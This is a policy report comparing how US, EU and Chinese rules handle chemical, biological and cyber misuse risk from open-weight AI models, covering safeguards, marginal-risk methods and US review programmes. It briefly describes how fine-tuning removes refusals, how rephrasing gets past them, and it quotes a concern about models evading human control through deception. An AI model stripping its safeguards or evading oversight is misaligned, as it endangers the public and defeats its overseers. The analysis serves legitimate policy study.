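# Open-weight AI models in US, EU and Chinese rules on chemical, biological and cyber misuse

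## What open weights are and which safeguards survive their release

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download and run. A developer that publishes weights cannot recall the copies or monitor how people use them. The United States, the European Union and China all promote open-weight models. All three also name chemical, biological and cyber misuse (deliberately using a model to cause harm) among the dangers of advanced AI. Whether these two positions are compatible depends a good deal on which safeguards against misuse still work after the weights are released.

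### Weights, services and licences

Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training. The newsletter aicentral, in *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, describes them as an encoding of the patterns that training extracted from the data, from associations between words to facts and rules of thumb for reasoning. The file for a large model can run to several hundred gigabytes, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model on private machines. Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model that Meta released on 15 October 2026, runs on two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Mistral Large 4, a French model with about a trillion parameters, is more demanding. Every example in its model card uses eight graphics processors, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

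People can use a closed model only through a service that the developer or a partner runs. They type into an app, or their programs send requests through an interface called an API. The weights stay on the servers that run the model.

The meaning of "open-source" is disputed. Under the EU's AI Act, a model is open-source if its developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on usage under a free and open-source licence. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains its own definition of open-source AI, also requires the full training code, a full account of what the training data contain, and the data themselves where the law allows. Most of what companies call open-source AI does not meet that standard. Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, accused Mistral of "open-washing" when it published the weights of its Mistral 3 family but not the training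 data. Of the two definitions, the AI Act's looser one has legal consequences.

A single company may now offer open-source, open-weight and closed models. In the US, Meta's Muse Spark Open is open-weight, the smaller Muse Glimmer is released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, and the more advanced Muse Wonder is closed. Meta's Alexandr Wang said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. In the EU, Mistral AI released Mistral Small 4 under Apache 2.0 (*Introducing Mistral Small 4*, 2026). Mistral Large 4 is open-weight but not open-source, because anyone offering it to others as a service needs a separate commercial licence. Mistral reserves a specialised variant for selected partners such as the security firm Orange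 Cyberdefense. For China, PBS's *What's the difference between closed, open-source and open-weight AI* lists DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen as open-weight examples. Alibaba released its 2025 Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0 but kept the largest, Qwen3-Max, on its own service.

Whether a model's weights can be downloaded matters much more for misuse than the licence does, because a clause about commercial hosting will not deter someone planning an attack.

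### What a download leaves behind

A request to a hosted model usually passes several checks. The user logs into an account, and a classifier, a program trained to recognise dangerous content, may inspect both the prompt and the answer. The service keeps logs, human reviewers can look at suspicious cases, and the company can suspend the account. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft set of voluntary guidelines for developers, treats such detection as infrastructure that a developer adds around the base model. The weights file contains only the base model. Someone who runs it on private machines has no account and sends the developer nothing, so the developer cannot filter or log their requests.

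Open-weight models also run on hosted services, which can monitor their customers. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) lists Baseten, Groq and Together AI among the companies that offer Muse Spark Open through an API. But a user with something to hide can download the model instead, and the developer then learns of misuse second-hand, from forums, news reports and security advisories.

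The file carries the model's trained behaviour, including its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning can change that behaviour. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data, which adjusts the weights. People mostly do this for ordinary reasons, such as fitting a general model to one trade, and the practice is common. The Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* reports that about 2.5 per cent of all models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, build on Qwen. Fine-tuning can also train a model to comply with requests it used to refuse, or add dangerous knowledge it lacked. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns of this even when customers fine-tune a hosted model over an API, and advises developers to consider when to allow it. Developers can't control fine-tuning once others have downloaded the weights.

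### Sorting the safeguards

NIST, the US standards agency that houses the institute, presents all of the guidelines as voluntary best practice. Their appendix gives examples of measures against misuse, grouped by the kind of action a developer takes. Grouping them instead by where each one operates shows which safeguards a developer loses by releasing the weights.

| Where it works | Measure | After anyone can download the weights |
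|---|---|---|
| Hosted service only | Monitoring: classifiers and reviewers detect misuse and block it | Private copies run without it |
| Hosted service only | Account limits: the company restricts or suspends users | A private copy needs no account |
| Hosted service only | Restricted access: risky capabilities go only to lower-risk users | Everyone gets every capability in the file |
| Hosted service only | Control of fine-tuning through the API | Each holder of a copy decides alone |
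| Hosted service only | Staged release: an API or a small audience comes first | The stage ends on publication, though fixes made during it remain |
| Inside the weights | Training-data filtering: the developer leaves out, say, biological sequence data | A holder can fine-tune on the missing material |
| Inside the weights | Refusal training | The model refuses until someone trains the refusals away |
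| Inside the weights | Unlearning: the developer reduces harmful knowledge after training | Further training may restore the knowledge |
| Inside the weights | Tamper-resistant training | Makes removal harder, by an amount that only experiments can show |
| Outside the model | DNA synthesis screening | Works as before |
| Outside the model | Repair of software and infrastructure vulnerabilities | Works wherever owners install the repair |
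| Outside the model | Cooperation with hosting platforms against versions built for misuse | Reaches public copies only |

Safeguards that depend on the developer hosting the model are the most effective against amateurs. For chemical and biological risks, the U.S. AI Safety Institute judges that basic API restrictions and user verification can manage many of the dangers by keeping unsophisticated actors out. It outlines a tiered system that would require an identity check for help synthesising scientific literature and proof of institutional affiliation for laboratory assistance, and would very tightly restrict anything close to weaponisation. Public weights cannot be tiered in this way, because everyone who downloads them gets the same access.

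Safeguards inside the weights have weaknesses even before anyone tampers with them. Models that decline a harmful request often comply when the user rephrases it or adds text to the prompt. A company that hosts its model can change its filters in response to a new trick, but a downloaded copy stays as vulnerable as it was. Filtering the training data is more thorough, since the model is never trained on the dangerous material, but the institute lists several limits. A model may generalise from the biology it did learn to the agents the developer left out, anyone with the weights can train it on the excluded data, and researchers with legitimate uses lose the capability too.

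Developers of open models still rely on this kind of safeguard because they have few others under their control. Mint reports that Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because others can modify open-weight models and deploy them independently. Mistral says that Large 4 refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it measured among open models, but concedes that the model could make real attacks easier, news.at reports. The figure comes from Mistral's own tests of the model as Mistral trained it, and does not measure how often a copy that somebody else has trained further would refuse. Whether any safeguard of this type can withstand such training is a separate research question.

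DNA synthesis screening is the clearest case of a safeguard outside the model. Companies that make DNA to order check the sequences and the customers before they ship, and the check works the same way whichever model, if any, the customer consulted. A model's developer can help these companies improve their screening but cannot run it for them. The appendix also contains a more drastic measure that does not fit in the table, which is to delay developing a model when no practical safeguard would be enough.

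### Release as a one-way step

A company that finds its hosted model giving dangerous help can return to an earlier version or withdraw the model. Once weights are widely available, the U.S. AI Safety Institute says, the options to roll back the model or prevent further sharing and modification are "severely limited". A hosting site can delete a public copy but not the copies people have already downloaded.

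This raises the standard that a pre-release test has to meet. Evaluators examine a model for a limited time with the prompts and tools they have, and users go on finding better ones afterwards. In its discussion of cyber capabilities, the institute concedes that evaluators cannot realistically recreate that decentralised process. It suggests leaving a safety margin between the risk that evaluators measured and the risk that the model may turn out to pose, and widening it where the harm would be severe or the estimate uncertain. The developer of a hosted model can start with a thin margin and correct mistakes later, but the margin for open weights has to cover any capability that anyone manages to add for as long as the copies remain useful. Evaluators should therefore test the model with its refusals trained away, because that is the version a determined attacker will use.

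Staged release is the main way to make the release of weights less abrupt. A developer can offer a model through an API first and publish the weights after seeing how people use it, or begin with a small audience and widen it. Mistral did something close to this with Large 4, opening a preview through its API on 6 October 2026 and publishing the weights on 29 October. But it had promised at the outset to publish them by the end of the month, so the preview looks more like a scheduled step than a test that could have stopped the release.

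In a cyber version of this idea, verified organisations get the model first, so they can find and fix vulnerabilities before unverified users get access. The institute acknowledges that defenders take time to adopt new tools, owners are slow to install patches, and many old systems can no longer receive patches at all. A head start of a few weeks will therefore leave many vulnerabilities unfixed.

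### Laboratories and networks

Someone who wants to use a chemical or biological weapon has to make or acquire the agent and then deliver it. That takes materials, equipment, usually some laboratory work, and the tacit skill gained from doing such work before. The U.S. AI Safety Institute expects models to help more readily with technical barriers, such as working out a laboratory protocol, than with operational ones, such as obtaining specialised equipment. An actor who overcomes only the technical barriers may do limited harm. For some routes a model adds little, since a group that can already buy industrial chemicals from legitimate suppliers does not need a model to explain how.

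The need for physical goods lets authorities intervene at points outside the model. Besides DNA synthesis companies, the institute names collections that distribute pathogen strains, contract research firms, and cloud laboratories that run experiments for remote customers. However, a model might also help someone get around these checkpoints. The institute notes that safeguards in this domain may have to be highly effective from the first day of deployment, because a transmissible agent can spread far beyond the place of its release.

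Cyberattacks have no comparable bottleneck. Once a model automates a step of an attack, the attacker can repeat that step without anyone acting in the physical world. In the institute's example, a model takes over a task that fills 20 per cent of an attacker's working time. Each attack then takes 0.8 times as long, so the attacker can attempt 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If harm rises in proportion to attempts, it rises by a quarter. Harm is unlikely to follow attempts exactly. The increase may be smaller if the additional targets are harder to break into, or larger if quicker attacks draw in new attackers. Models can also raise the success rate of each attempt, or guide people who could not otherwise have attacked at all.

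Cyber misuse is difficult for any rule to address because defenders want the same help as attackers. A request to find flaws in code looks the same whether it comes from a programmer who will fix them or from an intruder, and a phishing email can pass as a draft of ordinary business correspondence. A developer can refuse to help disperse a pathogen with almost no effect on legitimate users, but refusing to look for vulnerabilities would greatly hinder defenders. An open-weight release gives both sides the tool on the same day. The institute considers it unsettled which side gains more and expects the answer to vary by capability.

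Publishing a model's weights removes the safeguards that depend on the developer hosting it, whether the risk is chemical and biological misuse or cyber misuse. Checks on materials and suppliers still protect against chemical and biological misuse, while protection against cyber misuse then depends mostly on how quickly people patch their systems.

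## The US guidance that judges open models by the risk they add

The loss of safeguards when a developer publishes a model's weights matters only if the model can help an attacker do something that was previously harder or impossible. In 2023 and 2024, US agencies therefore based their approach to open weights on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to the baseline that exists without it.

### From an executive order to a decision to monitor

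President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It introduced the term "dual-use foundation model" for the systems that most worried the government. In the order's definition, such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters, learns from broad data, generally without human labelling, and works in a wide range of contexts. It also performs very well, or "could be easily modified" to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, public health or safety. The order gives three examples of these tasks:

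- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities in many kinds of target
- permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation

Because the definition covers models that could be "easily modified", an open-weight model that refuses every dangerous request at release still meets it if a little fine-tuning would make the model comply. The U.S. AI Safety Institute repeats the definition in its guidelines and adds that safeguards for end users do not exempt a model. The phrase "substantially lowering the barrier" also implies a comparison with how high the barrier was before.

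The order directed the Commerce Department to consult the public and report to the president on the risks, benefits and possible regulation of open weights, but it did not restrict them. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the department's telecommunications and internet policy agency, carried out the task. It opened the consultation on 26 February 2024 with *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) and published its findings that July in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

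The method is set out in the chapter NTIA's *Background*. There the agency defines marginal risks and benefits as those that widely available weights add, compared with closed models or with other technologies. For the purpose of recommending policy, a risk has to meet three conditions:

- It is greater when the weights are widely available than when they are closed.
- It is greater with dual-use foundation models than with smaller AI models or with other technology, such as search engines.
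- It comes from future releases, over and above what already-released weights make possible.

Under these conditions, a model's explanation of how a pathogen spreads does not count as added risk if a search engine finds it just as easily, if closed models give it to the same people, or if a model that anyone can already download gives it too. NTIA wanted to avoid stricter rules for open models than for other systems with a similar balance of benefits and risks. It also reasoned that restrictions work best on weights that nobody has released yet. But it warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

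NTIA found that risks meeting all three conditions are difficult to assess on current evidence. According to Public Knowledge, a US advocacy group, NTIA's report found too little evidence to justify restricting the availability of weights. That conclusion covers CBRN and cyber misuse, since convincing evidence on either would have been a reason to restrict, but it does not mean that NTIA found these risks to be small. NTIA's chapter *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* says that marginal risk would be extremely difficult to quantify even with a perfect forecast of a model's performance.

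The law firm Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) quotes the report's conclusion that "the government should not restrict the wide availability of model weights". In the title of a fact sheet, NTIA (2024) described its position as monitoring without mandated restrictions. According to the summary in the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the government would measure how long open models take to match leading closed ones, develop benchmarks and definitions for possible action, and keep enough experts on staff to judge the results. If the evidence warranted it, the government could then restrict access to models or take other measures to reduce the risk.

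NTIA therefore left open the possibility of restrictions. The benchmarks had not yet been developed, so a developer could not tell from the report which test results would lead the government to act.

NTIA also acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after the models in question were public. It proposed watching closed models as a leading indicator, because open models were likely to reach similar capabilities within months or years. Respondents to the consultation disagreed about the length of this lag. The Center for AI Policy put it at about a year and a half, and Unlearn.AI at six months to a year. Stability AI, which develops open models, thought it had shrunk from about 28 months to eight or ten. Meta said that nobody could give a general estimate.

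Monitoring works only if the government can notice a danger and respond before open models catch up with closed ones. NTIA's report came out nine months after the order that requested it. With a lag of eight months, an open model could match a worrying closed one before a similarly long review had finished.

The 10-billion-parameter floor that NTIA took from the order is another gap. NTIA conceded that many highly capable open models are smaller than this, and that better training lets small models match older large ones. A capability could therefore fall outside the definition once someone fits it into a model below the floor.

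### The framework of Kapoor and colleagues

The idea of marginal risk had academic support. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to assess it. The paper is dated one day after NTIA opened its consultation, and several organisations cited it in their comments. The U.S. AI Safety Institute later cited both the paper and NTIA's report when it adopted the term "marginal risk". The paper's 25 authors include academics from Princeton, Stanford and elsewhere, and employees of Meta, GitHub, Hugging Face and Mozilla, all of which have an interest in open software or models. The authors wrote in a personal capacity.

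Kapoor and colleagues wanted to explain why researchers looking at the same facts disagreed sharply. One study had found that an open model could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Critics replied that the information was already on the internet. Both statements can be true, and neither shows how much risk the model adds. Kapoor and colleagues therefore divided the assessment of added risk into six steps and applied them to automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software.

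| Step | What the analyst has to establish | Answer for automated vulnerability detection |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | Lone hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit |
| Existing risk | How much danger exists without open models | Attackers already have automated tools, and one usable flaw is enough |
| Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Defenders use the same tools, add layers of protection and pay people who report flaws |
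| Evidence of marginal risk | What open models add | No known case of malicious users automating the search with an open model |
| Ease of defence | How defences could adapt | Models can extend testing tools and help analysts understand malware |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What would change the answer | Defenders must keep better access to the best tools, and invest in using them |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk in this area at the time. Llama 2 was then a prominent open model, so the conclusion applies to models of that generation. It also depends on the assumptions in the last row, and the analysis would have to be redone if attackers gained equal access to the best tools or defenders failed to adopt them. The conclusion covers only the search for vulnerabilities. They say that writing malware needs a separate analysis, and criticise discussions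 that lump different cyber threats together.

The framework can also produce findings against open models. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it to sexual images made without the consent of the people shown, they found considerable marginal risk and few plausible defences. People had already used open models to produce such images in large numbers, and fine-tuning let them target particular individuals.

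Kapoor and colleagues also assessed seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. The studies on biosecurity and cybersecurity both lacked evidence of marginal risk. They considered these studies insufficient on their own to show that open models increase the danger, but did not call them wrong.

The framework does not settle what to do when evidence is missing. NTIA chose to allow release and monitor for risks. Someone more worried about an irreversible mistake could accept the same analysis and ask developers to wait. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not a complete guide to release decisions. It does not provide a way to weigh benefits against risks, leaves out the downsides of not releasing a model, and cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of.

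### From the first NIST draft to the second

NTIA was advising the government, whereas the U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote its guidelines on misuse risk for developers. The institute published the first draft, NIST AI 800-1, in July 2024. Comments were due by 9 September, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024).

Two industry groups wanted changes to the draft. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) thought it overestimated how well anyone could measure misuse risk. SIIA asked the institute to give technical guidance where it existed and to label the remaining practices "aspirational". It also objected that the draft treated all dual-use models alike. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, submitted a detailed response in September and later said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

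Open-model advocates had already made their main argument to NTIA, with GitHub asking officials to compare open models with closed ones and with dangerous information available in books and through internet searches. GitHub said the evidence did not justify government restrictions. Databricks went further, arguing that developers should be free to release weights even for the most advanced models.

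The institute published a second draft in January 2025. NIST's announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, says the draft takes account of comments from more than 70 experts in industry, academia and civil society. The draft addresses several of the complaints. It limits the guidelines to marginal risk and advises developers to compare a model with the tools attackers already have, including existing models. The institute also admits that measurement methods are "still nascent" and that developers may not be able to meet some of the objectives fully. This partly meets SIIA's request, though the draft does not label individual practices as aspirational.

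The second draft also accommodates developers who publish weights. It treats public release as one of several ways to distribute a model. It advises protecting weights against theft only "if necessary", which is sensible when the developer plans to publish them. If a developer can no longer reduce access after misuse, the institute suggests that the developer apply what it has learned to decisions about future models. These changes make the guidelines easier for open developers to follow, but they do not replace the controls that developers lose when they release weights.

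In a separate section, the institute describes how the rest of the supply chain can help: cloud companies, hosting platforms, firms that adapt models, outside evaluators, researchers, government agencies and users. For example, a company that fine-tunes an open model can start with the original developer's risk information and then assess its own version, but an attacker who changes a private copy will not follow the guidance.

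Two appendices apply the general method to particular kinds of misuse. In the one on chemical and biological weapons, the institute suggests assessing how severe the harm would be, how likely a model is to help someone overcome a barrier, and the "counterfactual effect", meaning what the model adds for a particular actor. A professional laboratory that can already synthesise a known pathogen may gain little. The appendix therefore includes separate example profiles for an organised violent group, a trained scientist and a lone actor with little expertise.

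The institute recommends measuring what a model adds through uplift studies, which compare people who have the model's help with people who do not. It wants enough participants to rule out a worrying effect, and asks researchers to look closely at the best performers, because an average can look harmless even if the model has helped a few people a great deal. When different tests of chemical or biological capability conflict, the institute advises erring on the side of caution, whereas NTIA had treated thin evidence as a reason not to restrict open models.

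The second draft was open for comment until 15 March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, one of the authorities the draft cites. A March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) describes the project as still active as of 14 August 2025. This second-hand report does not show that NIST finished the guidelines, so they are best treated as an unfinished draft.

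### Putting a number on marginal risk

In the second draft's appendix on cyber misuse, the U.S. AI Safety Institute turns the example from the previous section, in which automating 20 per cent of an attacker's work allows 25 per cent more attacks, into an estimate of marginal risk. If the present harm is 1 and rises in line with the number of attacks, the marginal risk is:

1.25 − 1 = 0.25 times the baseline

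To estimate this in dollars, a developer needs a figure for current harm. If attacks of this kind cost their victims a hypothetical $10 billion a year, the model would add $2.5 billion. The institute says the baseline should include indirect losses, such as lost business, and the cost of defences. Some harms, including damage to national security or privacy, may be hard to express in dollars.

A model's effects on the number of attackers, their attempts and their success rate can multiply. If a model raises each of these by 10 per cent, total harm becomes 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.33 times the baseline. Open weights are likely to have the most effect on the number of attackers, because the developer cannot refuse anyone access.

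For rare disasters, the institute suggests a different calculation: multiply the impact by the increase in likelihood. Suppose an attack would cost $1 trillion and a model raises its annual probability from 10 in 10,000 to 11 in 10,000. The marginal risk is $1 trillion × 0.0001, or $100 million a year. No expert can estimate such a small change in probability with much confidence, and if the true increase were ten times larger, the marginal risk would be $1 billion a year. Estimates are especially difficult for biological weapons, where the institute says there is little historical data on attacks.

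### When the baseline moves

Each release can become part of the baseline for the next. In a hypothetical example, three open models come out one after another, and each adds 25 per cent to the risk that exists on the day of its release.

| Release | Risk before | Added by this release | Risk after | Total rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 25 per cent |
| Second | 1.25 | 0.31 | 1.56 | 56 per cent |
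| Third | 1.56 | 0.39 | 1.95 | 95 per cent |

If three releases each raise the risk by 25 per cent, the risk reaches 1.25³ = 1.95 times its original level. Each developer can truthfully report an increase of 25 per cent, so a regulator that accepted increases of that size would approve all three models. The problem gets worse if developers release similar models at about the same time. The first developer has to account for the whole increase, while one that releases an equally capable model a week later can report that it adds almost nothing.

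The choice of baseline causes this. NTIA's conditions measure a future model against weights that are already public, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute tells developers to take account of existing models. Kapoor and colleagues, in their second step, instead ask how much risk would exist without any open models. Against that baseline, all three releases count towards the total, although the baseline can still rise as closed models and other tools improve.

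Defenders of marginal risk reasonably reply that a decision about the third model can affect only what that model adds. Blocking it would prevent an increase of 0.39, but the 0.56 from the earlier releases would remain because nobody can recall those weights. On this view, a moving baseline reflects the choice that a developer or regulator faces. Judging the third model by the full rise of 95 per cent would include harm that blocking it could not prevent.

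Defences can also improve between releases, as Kapoor and colleagues stress in their fifth step. If each release raises risk by 25 per cent and defenders then cut it by 20 per cent, risk does not grow, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. If they cut it by only 10 per cent each time, risk reaches about 1.42 times its starting level after three releases. The increases may also overlap. If three models automate the same 20 per cent of an attacker's work, the second and third may add nothing once the first is public.

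These replies justify using marginal risk to judge a single release, but they do not show that a series of releases is acceptable, because no developer is responsible for the total increase in risk. The second draft recommends that developers update their estimates as conditions change and compare earlier predictions with what happened. This would help, but the draft has no step for adding up successive increases and lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance. A simple remedy would be to report the risk each model adds against both today's baseline and the baseline at a fixed date. The first figure would inform the decision on that model, and the second would show whether a series of small increases had added up to a large one.

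### Comparing a new model with an older one

Measuring a model's effect directly is expensive, especially in a laboratory, so the institute allows developers to compare a new model with a proxy model, one already in use with similar capabilities. In its biological example, researchers have found in laboratory tests that model A gives real help with synthesising a virus. Model B scores much lower than A on questions about laboratory troubleshooting. The developer of B might conclude, without repeating the laboratory study, that B's risk is manageable.

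Even when both models are distributed in the same way, this reasoning has a weakness, because a model can be much less helpful than a dangerous one and still be dangerous. B's lower score would be reassuring if the laboratory study had found that A gave no meaningful help. The institute's cyber example is more cautious. If a new model does worse than publicly available models in hacking competitions, that is some evidence that it is unlikely to be much better at finding real vulnerabilities.

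The comparison becomes much less reliable when A is closed and B is open. Suppose that A's raw ability to help an attacker is 100 and B's is 60. A's service blocks 90 per cent of harmful requests, so the help that gets through amounts to 10. B has no service to block requests, and attackers can train away its refusals, so all 60 is available. B therefore offers attackers six times as much help as A, although a developer who looked only at test scores would conclude that B was safer.

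The answer depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work. If A's service blocked only 30 per cent of harmful requests, 70 per cent would get through and B would offer less help than A. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe. NTIA notes that users can get around some safeguards on closed models, though open models have far fewer safeguards overall. The U.S. AI Safety Institute says that few techniques exist for testing whether safeguards are adequate in real conditions. Developers therefore cannot yet measure well what share of harmful requests a closed model would block.

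Real-world evidence has the same problem. If a closed model has been in use for a year with little sign of misuse, its safeguards may be the reason, so that record is weak evidence of how people would use a model without them. A score from the day of B's release also leaves out any capability that later fine-tuning adds.

The institute's general advice contains most of what is needed to correct for this. The institute tells developers to consider how a proxy model differs from the new one, how well the proxy's safeguards work, and how many people will have access and of what kind. It also recommends testing models without their safeguards and fine-tuning them to bring out their full ability. The biological example mentions none of these adjustments, and a developer who copied it could easily miss them. A fair comparison would remove the refusals from both models and give both the same tools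 and training. That would show whether B is less capable than A. To show that B is also less risky, the developer would still have to account for A's monitoring and account controls, which B will not have. An older open model is a better proxy because people have already been able to modify it and use it without supervision.

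## US promotion of open models since 2025 and the misuse checks that remain

In 2024 NTIA advised against restricting open weights because it found too little evidence to justify it. A year later the Trump administration began promoting them. It kept some checks on misuse, but the federal ones are nearly all voluntary. One of them, a review of models with advanced hacking ability, reportedly excludes open-weight models.

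### The case in the Action Plan

The White House set out its policy on open models in July 2025 in *America's AI Action Plan*, under the heading "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI" (full text in the AGORA archive of AI laws and policies, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The section gives practical reasons first: start-ups can build on an open model without depending on the company that made it, many businesses and governments hold data too sensitive to send to a closed provider, and academics often need the weights to run rigorous experiments.

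The plan also supports open models for a strategic reason. They could become global standards in research and some areas of business, so the administration wants the leading ones to be American and "founded on American values". This support was somewhat surprising because, according to Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025), some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the US shared.

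Under the plan, developers decide whether to publish their weights, and the government tries to make publishing easier. Companies that need a lot of computing power often have to sign long contracts with the largest cloud providers, and most academics and many start-ups cannot afford these. The administration proposes spot and forward markets for computing power, like those for commodities, and wider access for researchers to private-sector computing, models and data. It also gives NTIA, which had earlier proposed monitoring open models for signs of danger, the job of encouraging small and medium-sized businesses to adopt them.

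### Testing under the plan

The administration accepts that the most powerful AI systems may soon create new risks of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Its plan assigns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, to evaluate frontier systems for these risks, together with their developers and other agencies that have the relevant expertise.

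The Action Plan states that because America leads in AI, the risks in American frontier models probably preview what foreign adversaries will soon have. NTIA had similarly treated closed models as an early sign of what open models would be able to do. The Action Plan applies the idea only to foreign adversaries, although an American open model that caught up with the frontier would make the same capability available to everyone.

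Neither the passage on open models nor the one on evaluation specifies what should happen if CAISI finds that a model awaiting open release gives real help with a pathogen. The developer decides whether to release the model, so the finding would serve as advice. With open weights, CAISI would have to give that advice before publication and persuade a company that has already paid for the training.

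The plan's biosecurity measures fit open release better because they work outside the model. The administration wants to require all institutions that receive federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from providers that screen sequences and verify customers, with enforcement rather than voluntary attestation. It also wants providers to share data on suspicious customers. But the purchasing requirement would cover only federally funded institutions, so someone planning an attack with private money could look for a provider that does not screen, unless the rule leads providers to screen all their customers.

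CAISI has done some of the testing. It has voluntary agreements with major developers to examine models before release for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical-weapons risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). But its capacity is small. In November 2026, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April that year, the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and has no permanent head.

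The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will let politics influence the findings, while others hope it will bring the centre more prominence and money.

The lack of published results matters especially for open models. The developer of a closed model runs the service, so it can act on a private report from CAISI. Once a model is open, those who could act on a warning include companies that host or fine-tune it and defenders of the systems it might be used to attack. Most of them have no contact with CAISI and would learn of a danger only if CAISI published its findings.

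### The federal review and its exemption

The federal review began with an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. In April Anthropic had warned that its Mythos model was adept at finding software vulnerabilities and had strictly limited its release. The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

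1. Agencies develop classified benchmarks of advanced cyber capability.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may ask whether a model they are building meets that standard.
4. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners.
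5. The government and the developer choose partners to receive early access, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

Participation is voluntary, and the order bars using this process to require a licence or clearance for publishing a model. The benchmarks cover only cyber capability, so the review adds nothing to CAISI's work on chemical and biological risks.

The order also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the discovery of software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches, and directs prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Like DNA screening, these measures work the same way whether the attacker used a closed or an open model.

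The order does not exempt open weights, but the framework that officials presented to AI companies in a private meeting on 4 August exempts open models made by US companies. Under the framework, the government asks to review only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026, Wall Street Journal). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption.

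The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that officials told the companies that Chinese open-weight models would not face testing either. The two accounts are compatible, because a framework covering only closed American models would exclude American open models and all Chinese models.

Although the review is voluntary, the exemption means that companies that publish weights avoid pressure to take part and a possible delay. Ramkumar reports that industry executives considered skipping the review risky, particularly if someone raised safety concerns afterwards, and that OpenAI delayed its latest models while officials finished the framework.

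None of these reports gives an official reason for the exemption. The closest is a speech by Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, at a security conference in Las Vegas. According to The Straits Times, he said the administration was interested in supporting American open-source AI, wanted a flexible framework, and thought a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the process. This is an argument against regulation in general, and it does not explain why a voluntary review should cover closed models but not open ones.

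A better defence would be that open models trail closed ones. If the government has already tested a closed model with some hacking ability, it knows what a later open model could do and has had time to warn defenders. But this works only if the lag is long enough, and The Straits Times describes a wave of Chinese open systems that rival top American ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July. The defence also assumes that the open model has no dangerous ability that the tested models lacked.

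Timing strengthens the case for including open models, since a review before release is the last chance to correct one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. He has a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open ones. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who argues that open models help security, also has a commercial interest, since Nvidia publishes them.

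No public document confirms whether the exemption still stands. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported the day after the meeting that officials were considering bringing open-weight models into the framework later. The White House had not published the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The administration's defenders justify the secrecy by citing national security and saying that the framework is still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmarks but none to hide how the programme works. The secrecy also favours companies that attended the briefings. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. If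 officials extend the review to open weights, these developers will know less about what it involves than competitors with closed models.

### The White House accord

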